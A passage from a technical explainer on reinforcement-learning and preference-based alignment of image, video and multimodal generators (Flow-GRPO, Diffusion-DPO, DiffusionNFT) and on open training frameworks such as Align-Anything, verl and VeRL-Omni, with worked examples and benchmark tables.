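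In the earlier flow-matching example, the pixel's mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.2, and a perfect network predicts v = −1.2. With s = 0.1, the deterministic step gives 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.32. Liu and colleagues used a = 0.7, which makes σ_t also 0.7 here, and the correction adds about 0.02. The new value comes from a bell curve with mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.22.

Suppose the sampler draws 0.45 and the finished picture scores well. If an update moves the mean from 0.34 to 0.36, the drawn value becomes about 1.04 times as probable. This ratio replaces the token ratio in the GRPO objective, which now averages over pictures and denoising steps. The drift penalty becomes the squared difference between the current and reference models' predicted directions, multiplied by a known factor.

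A real picture has thousands of such values. The code for this step in *UniRL-Zero* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages their log-probabilities instead of adding them. If each of 10,000 values became 1.001 times as probable, the true ratio for the whole step would be about 22,000, far beyond any clipping limit, but averaging would give a ratio of only 1.001.

Every step also receives the same advantage. If the early steps place four cups correctly and a late step blurs their handles, a low score makes the early steps less likely as well as the late one. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) instead assigns credit to individual steps.

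Sampling takes up much of the training time. Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training and the usual 40 afterwards, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The 10-step pictures had visible flaws, but GRPO depends only on which pictures in a group are better.

### Results for Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately for three goals. The first was to do well on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects, in the right number, colours and positions. A program detects the objects and computes the reward, so a picture with three cups when the prompt asked for four gets 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The second was to render text accurately, with a reward that falls as the number of wrong characters rises. The third was a high PickScore, which comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons.

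Liu and colleagues checked for side effects by computing DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, on a separate set of prompts.

| Goal and measure | Before | After Flow-GRPO | After Flow-GRPO without the drift penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composition: GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Composition: DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Text in pictures: accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Text in pictures: DeQA | 4.07 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
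| Preference: PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.41 |
| Preference: DeQA | 4.07 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

Programs and reward models, not human judges, produced all of these scores. In each case, the measure that improved most was also the training reward, so a large gain is expected.

The model's improvement in composition generalized beyond its training data. After training on prompts with two to four objects, its accuracy on prompts with five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On 20 kinds of objects left out of training, its overall GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.90.

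The drift penalty prevented reward hacking that did not show up in the task scores. Without it, GenEval scores were just as high, but image quality dropped sharply. Training on PickScore without the penalty preserved image quality, but the images for a given prompt became nearly identical regardless of the starting noise. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues still occasionally saw reward hacking on some prompts.

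### Diffusion-DPO: denoising error in place of probability

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, trains on fixed pairs of pictures without sampling new ones. According to *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), it was the first method to apply DPO to diffusion models. The derivation starts from the ordinary DPO loss and makes four changes:

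1. Replace each picture's probability with the probability of its whole denoising trajectory. The log-ratio of a trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps.
2. Fill in the noisy pictures along the way, since a preference pair contains only the finished ones. Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the finished pictures, as in pretraining. A variant called D3PO uses noisy pictures from the model's own sampling instead, as *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains.
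3. Train on one random step at a time instead of the whole trajectory. The function −log σ is convex, so the loss for an average is never larger than the average of the losses. This rule is Jensen's inequality, and *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes the result as an upper bound on the trajectory loss.
4. Approximate each step's log-probability with the denoising error. The better the network predicts the noise in a picture, the more probable the step counts as being.

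Write E(y) for the squared error when the model in training predicts the noise added to picture y, and E_ref(y) for the reference model's error on the same noisy picture. The loss is then:

Diffusion-DPO loss = − log σ( −K · [ (E(y_w) − E_ref(y_w)) − (E(y_l) − E_ref(y_l)) ] )

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the scale factor K as the product of β, the number of steps, and a weight for the noise level.

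Suppose the reference model has an error of 1.00 on both pictures. After some training, the model's error is 0.90 on the preferred picture and 1.05 on the rejected one. The differences from the reference model are −0.10 and +0.05, so the term in square brackets is −0.15. With K = 10, the input to the sigmoid is 1.5 and the loss is −log 0.818, or about 0.20. At the start of training, when both models had the same errors, the loss was 0.693.

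This method shares DPO's weakness. Errors of 1.05 and 1.20 also give a bracket of −0.15 and a loss of 0.20, even though the model has become worse at denoising both pictures, which could damage its general ability to remove noise.

The upper bound in the third step can also be loose. If the sigmoid input is 3 at one noise level and −1 at another, the loss at their average is 0.31, but the average of the two losses is 0.68. Training then focuses on the noise level where the model is behind, even though, across the whole trajectory, the model already favours the preferred picture. Zheng and colleagues consider such approximations a systematic bias in the method.

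Diffusion-DPO requires less computation than reinforcement learning because it can reuse existing human comparisons. Reinforcement learning needs new samples after each update, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with a DPO method for flow models and found that Flow-GRPO reached higher rewards. DPO came second when they regularly collected new images from the updated model. But they used a reward model or a program to choose the winners and losers, so the test doesn't show how well DPO would do with human labels.

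### DiffusionNFT: learning from finished pictures

Zheng and colleagues avoid probabilities altogether. Their method, DiffusionNFT, samples a group of pictures for each prompt, scores them and converts the scores to values between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½ · clip( (score − group average) / Z, −1, 1 )

Z is a scaling factor. An average picture gets r = 0.5, and a much better one gets 1. The method then adds new noise to each finished picture, exactly as in pretraining. The correct direction u is again noise − image. The loss is:

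DiffusionNFT loss = r · ‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v⁻ − u‖²

v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v

v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v

Here v is the prediction of the model being trained, and v_old is the prediction of the model that made the pictures. When β = 1, v⁺ equals v, and v⁻ is v reflected through v_old.

For a single pixel with u = −1.2 and v_old = −1.0, the loss for a picture with r = 1 is lowest at v = −1.2, so the model learns to reproduce the picture. For r = 0, the loss is lowest at v = −0.8, which is equally far from v_old in the opposite direction. The best value is −1.1 at r = 0.75 and −1.0, or no change, at r = 0.5. Zheng and colleagues also used β = 0.1 to raise rewards faster. The target for r = 1 is then −3.0, ten times as far from v_old, which helps explain why small values of β are less stable.

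Because the method uses only finished pictures, it works with any sampler and doesn't have to store trajectories. When Zheng and colleagues removed the second half of the loss, which uses the bad pictures, rewards collapsed almost at once. By contrast, training language models only on their good answers works fairly well.

The model that makes the pictures also has to change at the right speed. Zheng and colleagues updated it as a moving average of the model in training. When they replaced it after every round, training progressed quickly at first and then collapsed, while changing it too slowly held back learning.

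In a direct comparison on GenEval, DiffusionNFT went from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because Zheng and colleagues left out classifier-free guidance, which image generators usually use. Guidance runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. With it, the same model starts at 0.63, so the gain over normal use is 0.35 rather than 0.74. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

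They also trained one model on five rewards and compared it with three Flow-GRPO models, each trained on one reward.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 |
| With guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 |
| Flow-GRPO trained on text | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 |
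| Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 |
| DiffusionNFT trained on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 |

The model trained on PickScore scored 0.54 on composition, compared with 0.63 for the original model with guidance. Rewarding pictures that people like therefore doesn't guarantee that they contain what the prompt describes. Training on several rewards avoided this trade-off. However, all the scores again come from programs or reward models.

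*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average direction over a longer stretch of the trajectory.

### Systems from 2026 and human votes

Human judges have evaluated Alibaba's image generator Qwen-Image-2.0. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training it with an adapted form of GRPO and several reward models. Each reward model was trained on a separate set of human preferences and scores one quality, such as how well the image matches the text.

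*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares the generator before and after reinforcement learning. Its overall text-to-image score on Qwen-Image-Bench rose from 55.23 to 57.84. Q-Judger, a model trained on more than 130,000 images labelled by 80 professional artists, assigned the scores.

For image editing, people voted between anonymous outputs from two models. After training, the generator's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose from 1256 to 1349. If the voting site uses the standard Elo scale, the 93-point gain means people would prefer the trained version in about 63 percent of direct comparisons. These votes are better evidence than a reward model's score, and they suggest a clear but moderate improvement.

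Votes of this kind can also supply the training reward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. During training, the developers randomly changed the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation so that the model would rely less on such surface features.

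The votes reflect a picture's overall appeal and don't explicitly measure whether it follows the prompt. The full reward therefore adds a score for including the requested content and a penalty for unwanted additions. Another penalty covers forms of reward hacking that the developers had already seen.

### What changes for video

The same losses work for video if x stands for a whole clip instead of one picture. The practical problems are harder, and Liu and colleagues discuss several of them as future work for Flow-GRPO.

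A video reward has to cover motion and consistency over time. Liu and colleagues suggest using object detectors or trackers as simple rewards. For the prompt "a dog catches a red ball on the beach", a tracker could check that the ball stays in one piece and doesn't jump between frames. But a ball that never moves would also pass, so if the consistency reward is too strong, the generator can raise its score by making clips in which little happens. A separate reward for motion counters this, but too much weight on it could favour frantic movement. Liu and colleagues expect balancing these goals to take careful tuning, and they don't expect simple rules to replace better reward models.

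Rollouts also take much more computation for video. With 24 outputs per prompt and 10 steps each, Flow-GRPO runs the network 240 times for a single prompt before it updates the model. If a compressed clip has 20 times as many tokens as a picture, attention over the whole clip takes 400 times as much computation in each run. The program then has to decode every clip into pixels for the reward model. Using fewer steps would reduce the computation, as it does for pictures, but a rough clip may flicker too much for the reward model to judge its motion.

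Memory limits the choice of method. For 24 clips and 10 denoising steps, Flow-GRPO keeps 264 arrays because it stores each clip's starting noise and the result of every step, while DiffusionNFT keeps only the 24 finished clips. Another approach differentiates the reward directly through the denoising steps. Zheng and colleagues point out that this takes so much memory that it can only train the last steps, when little noise is left. By then a clip's main movements are probably fixed.

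DPO avoids rollouts during training if the developers already have pairs of clips from recent enough generators.

The choice of reward can matter more than whether to use reinforcement learning. In the LTX-2 experiment by Huang and colleagues, training on separate metrics raised the generator's share of human choices by 17.5 points over the original model's, and replacing those metrics with VA-Judger added another 34.7 points.

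### Models that both read and produce images

Some models combine a VLM with an image generator. *UniRL-Zero* builds one from Qwen2.5-VL 3B and a diffusion model with 1.6 billion parameters. A small transformer passes information from the language model to the diffusion model. The paper describes six ways to use reinforcement learning on such a model.

| Scenario | Input and output | Role of the language model | Trained in the experiments? |
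| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Text reasoning | text → text | writes the answer | no |
| 2. Reasoning about images | image and text → text | writes the answer | no |
| 3. Image generation | text → image | encodes the prompt | yes |
| 4. Image editing | image and text → image | encodes the instruction | yes |
| 5. Generation with reasoning | text → text → image | writes a more detailed prompt | yes |
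| 6. Generation with reflection | text → image → text → image | criticises the first picture | yes |

Wang and colleagues left out the first two scenarios because other researchers had already studied them. For the rest, they used GRPO with one loss for the language model's tokens and another for the denoising steps, both using the same advantage. If the model expands "four cups on a shelf" into a detailed description and then draws four cups, training makes both the description and the denoising steps more likely.

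In the third scenario, ordinary image generation, the GenEval score rose from 0.69 to 0.80. In the fifth, where the language model first reasoned about the prompt and wrote a more detailed one, it reached 0.85. Reasoning helped most with the positions of objects, where the score was 0.32 before training, 0.35 after training on image generation and 0.50 with reasoning. The diffusion model had also received extra supervised training on 10,000 detailed captions before the fifth scenario, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. A program computed the GenEval scores, and GenEval's prompts resembled those used in training.

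The fourth scenario was editing. The model had to carry out an instruction and then undo it, for example by adding a forest background and then removing it. One reward measured how close the final picture was to the original. A model could maximize that reward by changing nothing, so two others measured how well it followed the instruction and the quality of the image. Wang and colleagues used only 200 examples and report that the model followed instructions better while preserving more of the original.

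In the sixth scenario, the language model judged whether a generated picture matched its prompt and was rewarded for correct verdicts. The diffusion model then tried to fix the faulty pictures. Both the verdicts and the corrections improved over about 1,500 training examples. This is some evidence that a model can learn to judge and to produce images together, but the training rewarded both skills directly.

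Training for image generation could also harm understanding. When Wang and colleagues used supervised training to teach the language model from written reflections about generated images, it quickly became worse at understanding images. They therefore froze the language model during supervised training and updated only the diffusion model.

It is unknown whether reinforcement learning causes similar damage. The method can update the language model and the diffusion model together, but Wang and colleagues report general tests of image understanding only for the model before reinforcement learning. That model scored 63.2 on one of these tests, MM-Vet, but the score mainly reflects the unchanged Qwen2.5-VL inside it.

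## What open alignment frameworks unify

Researchers usually publish a training method with code for one or two models. That code often mixes the algorithm with details of the model, so moving Flow-GRPO from Stable Diffusion to another image generator can mean rewriting much of it. In *Flow-Factory*, Ping, Jia and colleagues (2026) call this a main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on flow models. Open alignment frameworks are shared software meant to avoid this repeated work.

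Their developers often describe them as "unified", which can mean any of four things:

- **Model loading:** one function loads every supported model, whatever its architecture.
- **Data format:** examples from different datasets end up in the same structure before training.
- **Algorithms:** the same DPO or GRPO code works for several models or modalities.
- **Rollouts and rewards:** one engine samples outputs, has them scored and passes the results to the trainer.

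Which of these matters depends on the training job. DPO on existing answers about photographs needs no rollouts, so it doesn't need the engine. When training a video generator with GRPO, the engine largely determines how long training takes.

### How Align-Anything works

PKU-Alignment, a research team at Peking University, released the Align-Anything software in July 2024. It accompanies the dataset and training method by Ji and colleagues. The software's documentation divides training into four steps: loading the model, preparing the data, running the model on the data, and updating the weights with a loss.

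Hugging Face's transformers library, which most open models use, has a different class for each architecture, so loading LLaVA requires a different class from loading the text model LLaMA. Align-Anything's AnyModel class looks up the model's type in a registry and picks the right class. The registry lists eight types by name, including LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2-Audio and Chameleon, and also accepts any model that transformers can load as an ordinary text generator.

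For LLaVA, the registered class adds nothing to the original class. MiniCPM-V, another VLM, needs custom code because it has no processor, the component that turns text and images into arrays of numbers. Its class also raises an error if the developer chooses ZeRO stage 3, which splits a model's weights across GPUs, so a common loading function doesn't guarantee that every model works with every training setting.

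For data, the developer writes a small formatter for each dataset. It can contain up to three functions, one for each kind of training.

| Function | Training method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| format_supervised_sample | SFT | one conversation with a question and an answer |
| format_preference_sample | reward models and DPO | two conversations, one with the preferred answer and one with the rejected answer |
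| format_prompt_only_sample | PPO | one conversation without an answer |

Images, sound and video travel separately, in a dictionary that goes with the conversations.

### One preference pair, from file to update

Suppose a record from align-anything-200k contains the photograph of the shelf and the question "How many cups are on the shelf?" Response 1 is "There are five cups and a kettle." Response 2 is "There are four cups." The field "overall_response" has the value 2, because the annotators preferred the second answer. Align-Anything processes the record as follows:

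1. The formatter reads the value 2 and marks response 2 as better and response 1 as worse. If the value is neither 1 nor 2, the function returns empty lists and the record produces no pair.
2. It builds two conversations. Both begin with a placeholder for the picture and the question, and each ends with one of the answers. The photograph itself goes into the dictionary.
3. A template turns each conversation into one string, with the model's own markers for the two speakers and for the position of the picture.
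4. The processor converts the strings to token numbers and the photograph to pixel values. It also pads the shorter string so that both have the same length.
5. The trainer computes the log-probability of each answer under the model in training and under the frozen reference model, which gives four numbers. It combines them in the DPO loss.
6. The optimiser changes the weights to lower that loss.

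Suppose the four-cup answer has a log-probability of −4.0 under the model in training and −4.5 under the reference model, and the five-cup answer has −12.0 and −11.0, respectively. The log-ratios are then +0.5 and −1.0. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.15), or about 0.62, and the update widens the gap between the two log-ratios.

The third step can go wrong if a model has no template of its own. Align-Anything first looks for a custom template, then for one in transformers, and otherwise uses a default that copies only the text. This default is unsuitable for a VLM that needs an image marker, because it leaves the marker out.

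In the first step, the formatter uses the overall choice but not the scores for separate criteria or the written critiques, so the scores and critiques do not affect an ordinary DPO update. The repository has a separate project folder for learning from language feedback.

### What Align-Anything covers

Align-Anything has a separate trainer for each combination of algorithm and modality. DPO for answers about images and DPO for generated images are different classes, because one needs token probabilities and the other needs a substitute such as the denoising error. Trainers can inherit shared code from one another, which reduces the duplication. align-anything's *Overview* lists the progress for six combinations of input and output:

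| Input → output | SFT | Reward model | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text → text | complete | complete | complete | complete |
| Text and image → text | complete | complete | complete | complete |
| Text and image → text and image | complete | complete | complete | complete |
| Text → image | complete | unfinished | complete | unfinished |
| Text → video | complete | unfinished | complete | unfinished |
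| Text → audio | complete | unfinished | complete | unfinished |

As of May 2025, the README in the project's repository has the same marks for these six rows and lists three more combinations. Two of them, answers about audio and answers about video, are complete for all four methods. The third, which takes text and video and produces a robot's actions, is complete only for SFT.

The unfinished parts are the ones reinforcement learning needs for generation models. PPO is complete, though, for models that take in and produce both text and images. For this case the team used Chameleon, which generates images as tokens.

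Align-Anything's fast rollout engine supports only text models. In March 2025, the team added vLLM, an open engine that runs language models efficiently, to PPO for these models, which cut a training run from about 150 minutes to 22. The team had added GRPO a month earlier, also for text.

Development has since stopped or nearly stopped. PKU-Alignment's GitHub page dates the last update to 27 November 2025. The repository tracker beam gives the same date for the last commit and classifies the project as "dying" in *Is PKU-Alignment/align-anything still actively maintained?* (2026). In October 2026, beam still showed the last commit as ten months old. The software can remain useful, but anyone who wants to train a newer model with it may have to write the support themselves.

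The published tests also cover less than the name suggests. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they had no open model that could take and produce every modality, so they tested their method on different models for different tasks. The software gives these models a common training procedure, but the tests don't show that one model can learn from all eight kinds of preference data together.

### The eval-anything benchmark

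Ji and colleagues built eval-anything to test what single-modality benchmarks miss. Its first part has 164 questions, each with text, sound and either a picture or a video. In one example, the picture shows a frightened person and the sound is a barking dog, so a model has to use both to explain the fear.

GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10 without seeing or hearing the material. It is given answers to each question from ten annotators, along with key terms that the researchers extracted for each modality. If an answer about the frightened person never mentions a dog, the grader can tell that the model probably missed the sound. Using ten annotators' answers also makes the grade depend less on one person's wording.

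The second part is about generation and covers three abilities:

- **Following instructions.** There are 100 prompts per modality. GPT-4o scores text and images. For sound and video, two smaller models answer multiple-choice questions about the output. All scores run from 0 to 10.
- **Choosing modalities.** Twenty-five annotators voted on which combination of text, visuals and sound would suit each request. The model gets the share of votes for the combination it produced. If it produced all three, it gets one third of that share.
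- **Fit between modalities.** A judge model, trained on 5,000 human preferences, scores how well each pair of outputs goes together.

Written out in full, the formula for the generation score is:

score = ½ · α · [ (S_T + S_V) · F_TV + (S_T + S_A) · F_TA + (S_V + S_A) · F_VA ]

Here α is the score for choosing modalities, S measures how well the model follows instructions in text (T), visuals (V) and audio (A), and F measures how well two of these modalities fit together. For GPT-4o, the published values give ½ · 0.266 · 29.8, or 3.96. A reply with all three modalities contributes three terms instead of one, so its share of votes is weighted by a third. The highest possible score is 10 either way.

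| Model | Understanding | Choice of modalities (α) | Text | Visuals | Audio | Generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.11 | 0.227 | 9.45 | 9.65 | 6.76 | 3.05 |
| GPT-4o | 3.87 | 0.266 | 9.51 | 9.70 | 6.64 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.07 | 0.177 | 6.70 | 9.51 | 4.83 | 2.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.20 | 0.231 | 7.69 | 9.58 | 5.15 | 3.08 |

The understanding scores look sensible. Llama 3.1, which received only the text, scored close to the minimum, so the questions can't be answered from their wording alone. Gemini scored highest, which Ji and colleagues attribute to its ability to process all the modalities.

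The generation scores are harder to interpret because every model in the test called the same image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, and the same audio generator, AudioLDM2, instead of making its own images and audio. All seven models in the full results scored between 9.30 and 9.70 on visuals, which probably reflects FLUX more than the models themselves. Llama, which cannot process images or audio, even finished slightly ahead of Gemini.

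The judge that scores fit agreed with human annotators 66.4 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent if it chose between two outputs. Ji and colleagues consider this rate normal for models of human preference, and it falls within the range of agreement among their own annotators on multimodal tasks. But the formula multiplies by the judge's scores, so the judge's mistakes directly affect the generation score. Raising GPT-4o's fit between text and visuals from 0.51 to 0.61 would add 0.26 to its generation score, nearly nine times the gap between Llama and Gemini.

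The team moved eval-anything to its own repository in March 2025 and last updated it that July. The published scores are for models from 2024, so readers can infer little from them about current models.

### Frameworks for models that answer in text

TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training, and SWIFT (also known as ms-swift) store much the same information as Align-Anything under different names. The table compares an example from the *TRL documentation* with one from the *Human Preference Alignment Training Documentation* for SWIFT 2.

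| | Align-Anything | TRL | SWIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | question | prompt | query |
| Preferred answer | response_1 or response_2 | chosen | response |
| Rejected answer | the other response | rejected | rejected_response |

SWIFT's record has an extra field for a list of image files. Converting a dataset from one format to another takes only a few lines of code, but the number of images that SWIFT accepts per record depends on the model.

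In SWIFT, the developer runs one command, "swift rlhf", and names the algorithm in an option. But the same name can refer to different losses in different frameworks. For example, to stabilise training, version 2 of SWIFT combines its DPO loss with an SFT loss on the preferred answer by default. The SFT loss also counteracts DPO's tendency to make the preferred answer less likely.

TRL uses the standard DPO loss by default. Mintlify's *DPO Trainer*, a copy of part of TRL's documentation, lists several alternatives and shows how to combine losses. One combination gives the standard loss a weight of 0.8, a second preference loss 0.2 and SFT 1.0. TRL can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and then remove that model from memory, because the answers in the dataset don't change during training. A developer comparing frameworks has to match all of these settings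 for the comparison to mean much.

Neither DPO trainer needs a rollout engine to generate answers during training when the dataset already contains them. verl, a framework for reinforcement learning on language models, is built around such an engine. Its documentation from January 2026 describes PPO, GRPO and similar methods as graphs of stages, such as sampling answers, scoring them and updating the model. One central process controls the order of the stages, and many processes carry out the work in parallel. Developers can then rearrange the stages for a new algorithm without changing how each stage uses the GPUs.

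Version 0.3.0.post0 of verl added support for images, with a recipe for training Qwen2.5-VL to reason about them. EasyR1 is a fork of verl adapted to vision-language models. In 2026, verl 0.8.0 separated the data from the central process's instructions, sending images and answers through their own queue. The developers report that multimodal training on 128 GPUs became up to twice as fast.

OpenRLHF also focuses on running the stages of reinforcement learning efficiently. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning et al., 2026) describes it as a framework that prioritizes ease of use and can sample new answers while training continues. Align-Anything's developers used OpenRLHF's design as a model when they added vLLM to their text-only PPO.

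### Why images and video needed new engines

Text frameworks use GPUs inefficiently even when images and video are only the input. Zhang and colleagues point out that a high-resolution picture can produce 50 times as many tokens as its accompanying prompt. A batch containing a 30-second clip may take ten times as long to process as a batch of text. If every stage waits for the whole batch, one slow clip leaves most of the GPUs idle.

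Relax, an engine from the social media company Xiaohongshu, trains models that take text, images, audio and video as input and answer in text. It splits each batch into smaller groups and passes each group on as soon as it is finished. A queue stores each example's text, images, audio and video in separate fields, so a stage that needs only the images can start while another process is still decoding the video.

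Relax can also run sampling and training at the same time on different GPUs. The copy of the model that samples answers then uses slightly outdated weights, and a single setting limits how many updates it may lag behind. In tests with Qwen3-Omni, a 30-billion-parameter model, each step took half as long as when sampling and training alternated on shared GPUs. Both modes reached a reward of about 0.93.

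Most of this gain probably has little to do with multimodal data, because the same change made a text-only model 1.76 times as fast. The two tests also differed in model size, type of GPU and permitted lag, so they don't show how much images and sound contributed to the difference. In the only direct speed comparison with verl, which used text, Relax was 1.2 times as fast as verl on 16 H800 GPUs with a 4-billion-parameter model.

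Rollouts for image and video models differ from those for text models. A language engine such as vLLM generates one token at a time and stops when the answer is complete. An image rollout requires a text encoder, many runs of the denoising network and a decoder. For Flow-GRPO, the engine must also record the denoising path and its log-probabilities. The reward may come from a VLM that needs GPU memory at the same time.

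VeRL-Omni, announced in May 2026, extends verl to image, video and sound generation by combining verl's training with the vLLM-Omni generation engine. Its main demonstration trained Qwen-Image to render text correctly. A vision-language model read the text in each image, and the reward depended on how well that text matched what the prompt asked for.

The first version of VeRL-Omni made poor use of the GPUs because it generated pictures almost one at a time. Each picture took ten denoising steps, and guidance doubled the number of network runs to 20. Version 0.2.0, from August 2026, packs several pictures into each run. According to its developers, this raised GPU utilisation from about 80 to about 100 percent and cut generation time by more than half. Memory limits how many requests can be packed together. For Qwen-Image at 512 pixels, the developers recommend 8 to 32, while the smaller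 Stable Diffusion 3.5 can handle 256.

| Change | Test conditions | Before | After | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeRL-Omni: several pictures per run | Qwen-Image with LoRA, text-rendering reward, generation only | 226 s | 108 s | 2.1 |
| VeRL-Omni: reward model on its own GPU | same task, whole step, 4 H800s before and 5 after | 420 s | 360 s | 1.2 |
| Flow-Factory: prompts encoded in advance | FLUX.1-dev, PickScore reward, whole step, 8 H200s | 144.0 s | 82.7 s | 1.7 |
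| Relax: sampling during training | Qwen3-Omni-30B, questions about images and sound, whole step, 16 H20s | 267.4 s | 133.6 s | 2.0 |

The developers of each framework ran these tests, and each row compares two settings of the same framework. The first row covers only part of a training step. If generation takes 226 seconds of a 420-second step, the improvement would shorten the step to about 302 seconds, making it 1.4 times as fast. The August post gives no step time that would confirm this, only the 420 and 360 seconds from the May announcement, which predate the change.

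Moving the reward model to a fifth GPU made each step faster but raised its GPU use by about 7 percent, from 1,680 to 1,800 GPU-seconds. Developers who pay by the GPU-hour might prefer the slower setting. The original Flow-GRPO code is a better baseline for judging the framework as a whole, and VeRL-Omni's documentation reports up to about 25 percent higher throughput than that code.

### When sampler and trainer disagree

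Fast sampling engines introduce a new source of error, because the sampler and the trainer use different code to compute the same probabilities. The probability ratio in GRPO should be 1 until the weights change. But if the trainer's log-probability is 0.2 higher than the sampler's, the ratio is 1.22, which is already outside the usual clipping range.

VeRL-Omni 0.2.0 fixed errors of this kind. Its developers report a correlation of 0.998 between the values from the sampler and the trainer in a run that trained Qwen3-Omni on visual mathematics problems. This is reassuring, but a correlation doesn't detect a constant offset. If every log-probability from the sampler were 0.2 too high, the correlation would still be 1.

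Zhang and colleagues studied a harder case, a text model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to different experts. Recording the choice of experts during sampling and reusing it in training reduced the mismatch between the two by about 38 percent. This made each step 1.9 percent slower in Relax and 32 percent slower in verl.

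### Exchangeable models, algorithms and rewards

Flow-Factory goes further than the other frameworks in separating the algorithm from the model. Ping and colleagues define a standard interface for each of four components: the model, the training algorithm, the reward model and the scheduler, which controls how much noise the sampler adds at each step. Users choose each component in a configuration file. Supporting five models and three algorithms then takes eight pieces of code instead of one for each of the fifteen combinations.

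This design was tested by training FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and a third method, AWM, changing one setting to switch between them. In all three runs, the PickScore reward rose about as it had with the original code, which is good evidence that the shared code implements the methods correctly. Because PickScore was the training reward, its rise doesn't show which method makes better pictures.

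Flow-Factory's speed-up in the table comes from encoding all the prompts before training and saving the results. This also reduced peak memory from 61.1 to 53.1 gigabytes per GPU, because the text encoder no longer stays loaded. The method only works if the encoder is frozen and the prompts are known beforehand. A model that writes a more detailed prompt during each rollout, as in one of the UniRL-Zero experiments, would still need the encoder during training.

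The framework can also combine several rewards, either by taking a weighted sum of the raw values or by normalising each reward first. The choice can change which picture scores higher. Suppose picture A has a text accuracy of 1.0 and a PickScore of 21, and picture B has 0.2 and 23. With equal weights, the sums are 22.0 and 23.2, so B scores higher because PickScore's values vary more. If each reward is first converted to an advantage within this group of two, A gets +1 for text accuracy and −1 for PickScore, B gets the reverse, and the two pictures tie.

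VeRL-Omni has a similar system of adapters for new models, but some differences between modalities remain. According to VeRL-Omni's *DPO Training*, its DPO recipe for models that answer questions about images, video and audio can't mix modalities in one batch, so a sampler groups the examples by modality first. The example configuration also freezes the parts of the model that process images and sound and trains only the language component.

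VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO* describes a trainer for image generators that, by default, samples several images for each prompt, scores them with a reward model or program, and uses the best and worst as a preference pair. Developers can supply existing human preferences instead and train with the same loss.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Date or version | Outputs it trains | What it unifies | Main limits |
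| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Align-Anything | July 2024, last commit November 2025 | text, images, video, audio | model loading, data format | separate trainers; PPO unfinished for text-to-image, text-to-video and text-to-audio |
| TRL | undated documentation | text | data format, DPO losses | options can change what "DPO" means |
| ms-swift (SWIFT) | version 2 | text | data format, one command for several algorithms | number of images depends on the model |
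| verl, with EasyR1 | 0.7 in January 2026, 0.8.0 later that year | text | algorithms, rollouts and rewards | training for image and video generators moved to VeRL-Omni |
| OpenRLHF | as of April 2026 | text | rollouts and training | centred on language models |
| Flow-Factory | February 2026 | images, video | model loading, algorithms, rewards | flow-matching models only |
| Relax | April 2026 | text | data format, rollouts and rewards | images, video and sound only as input |
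| VeRL-Omni | May 2026, 0.2.0 in August, 0.3.0 by November | text, images, video, audio | algorithms, rollouts and rewards | new models need an adapter; some DPO batches can't mix modalities |

VeRL-Omni has changed the most since its announcement. In May 2026, only the methods for Qwen-Image were ready. Version 0.2.0 added image editing, video generation with Wan2.2 and joint generation of video and sound with LTX-2.3. It also added GSPO, a relative of GRPO, and DPO for Qwen3-Omni. Version 0.3.0 followed between late August and mid-November. vLLM's blog lists wider support for sampling during training, a new default trainer, and more recipes for generating video with sound and for multimodal understanding.

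By late October 2026, VeRL-Omni's documentation also covered DiffusionNFT, AWM and training for a speech generator. This makes it the closest of the eight frameworks to a common engine for every modality. It still uses different losses for tokens and denoising steps because the underlying models require them.

### What developers still have to supply

No framework can verify that a preference label is right. In the cups example, changing "overall_response" from 2 to 1 would produce an equally valid pair, and the same code would train the model to prefer the wrong count. With VeRL-Omni's default for Diffusion-DPO, the labels depend on a reward model's scores, so any mistake in those scores can become a wrong label.

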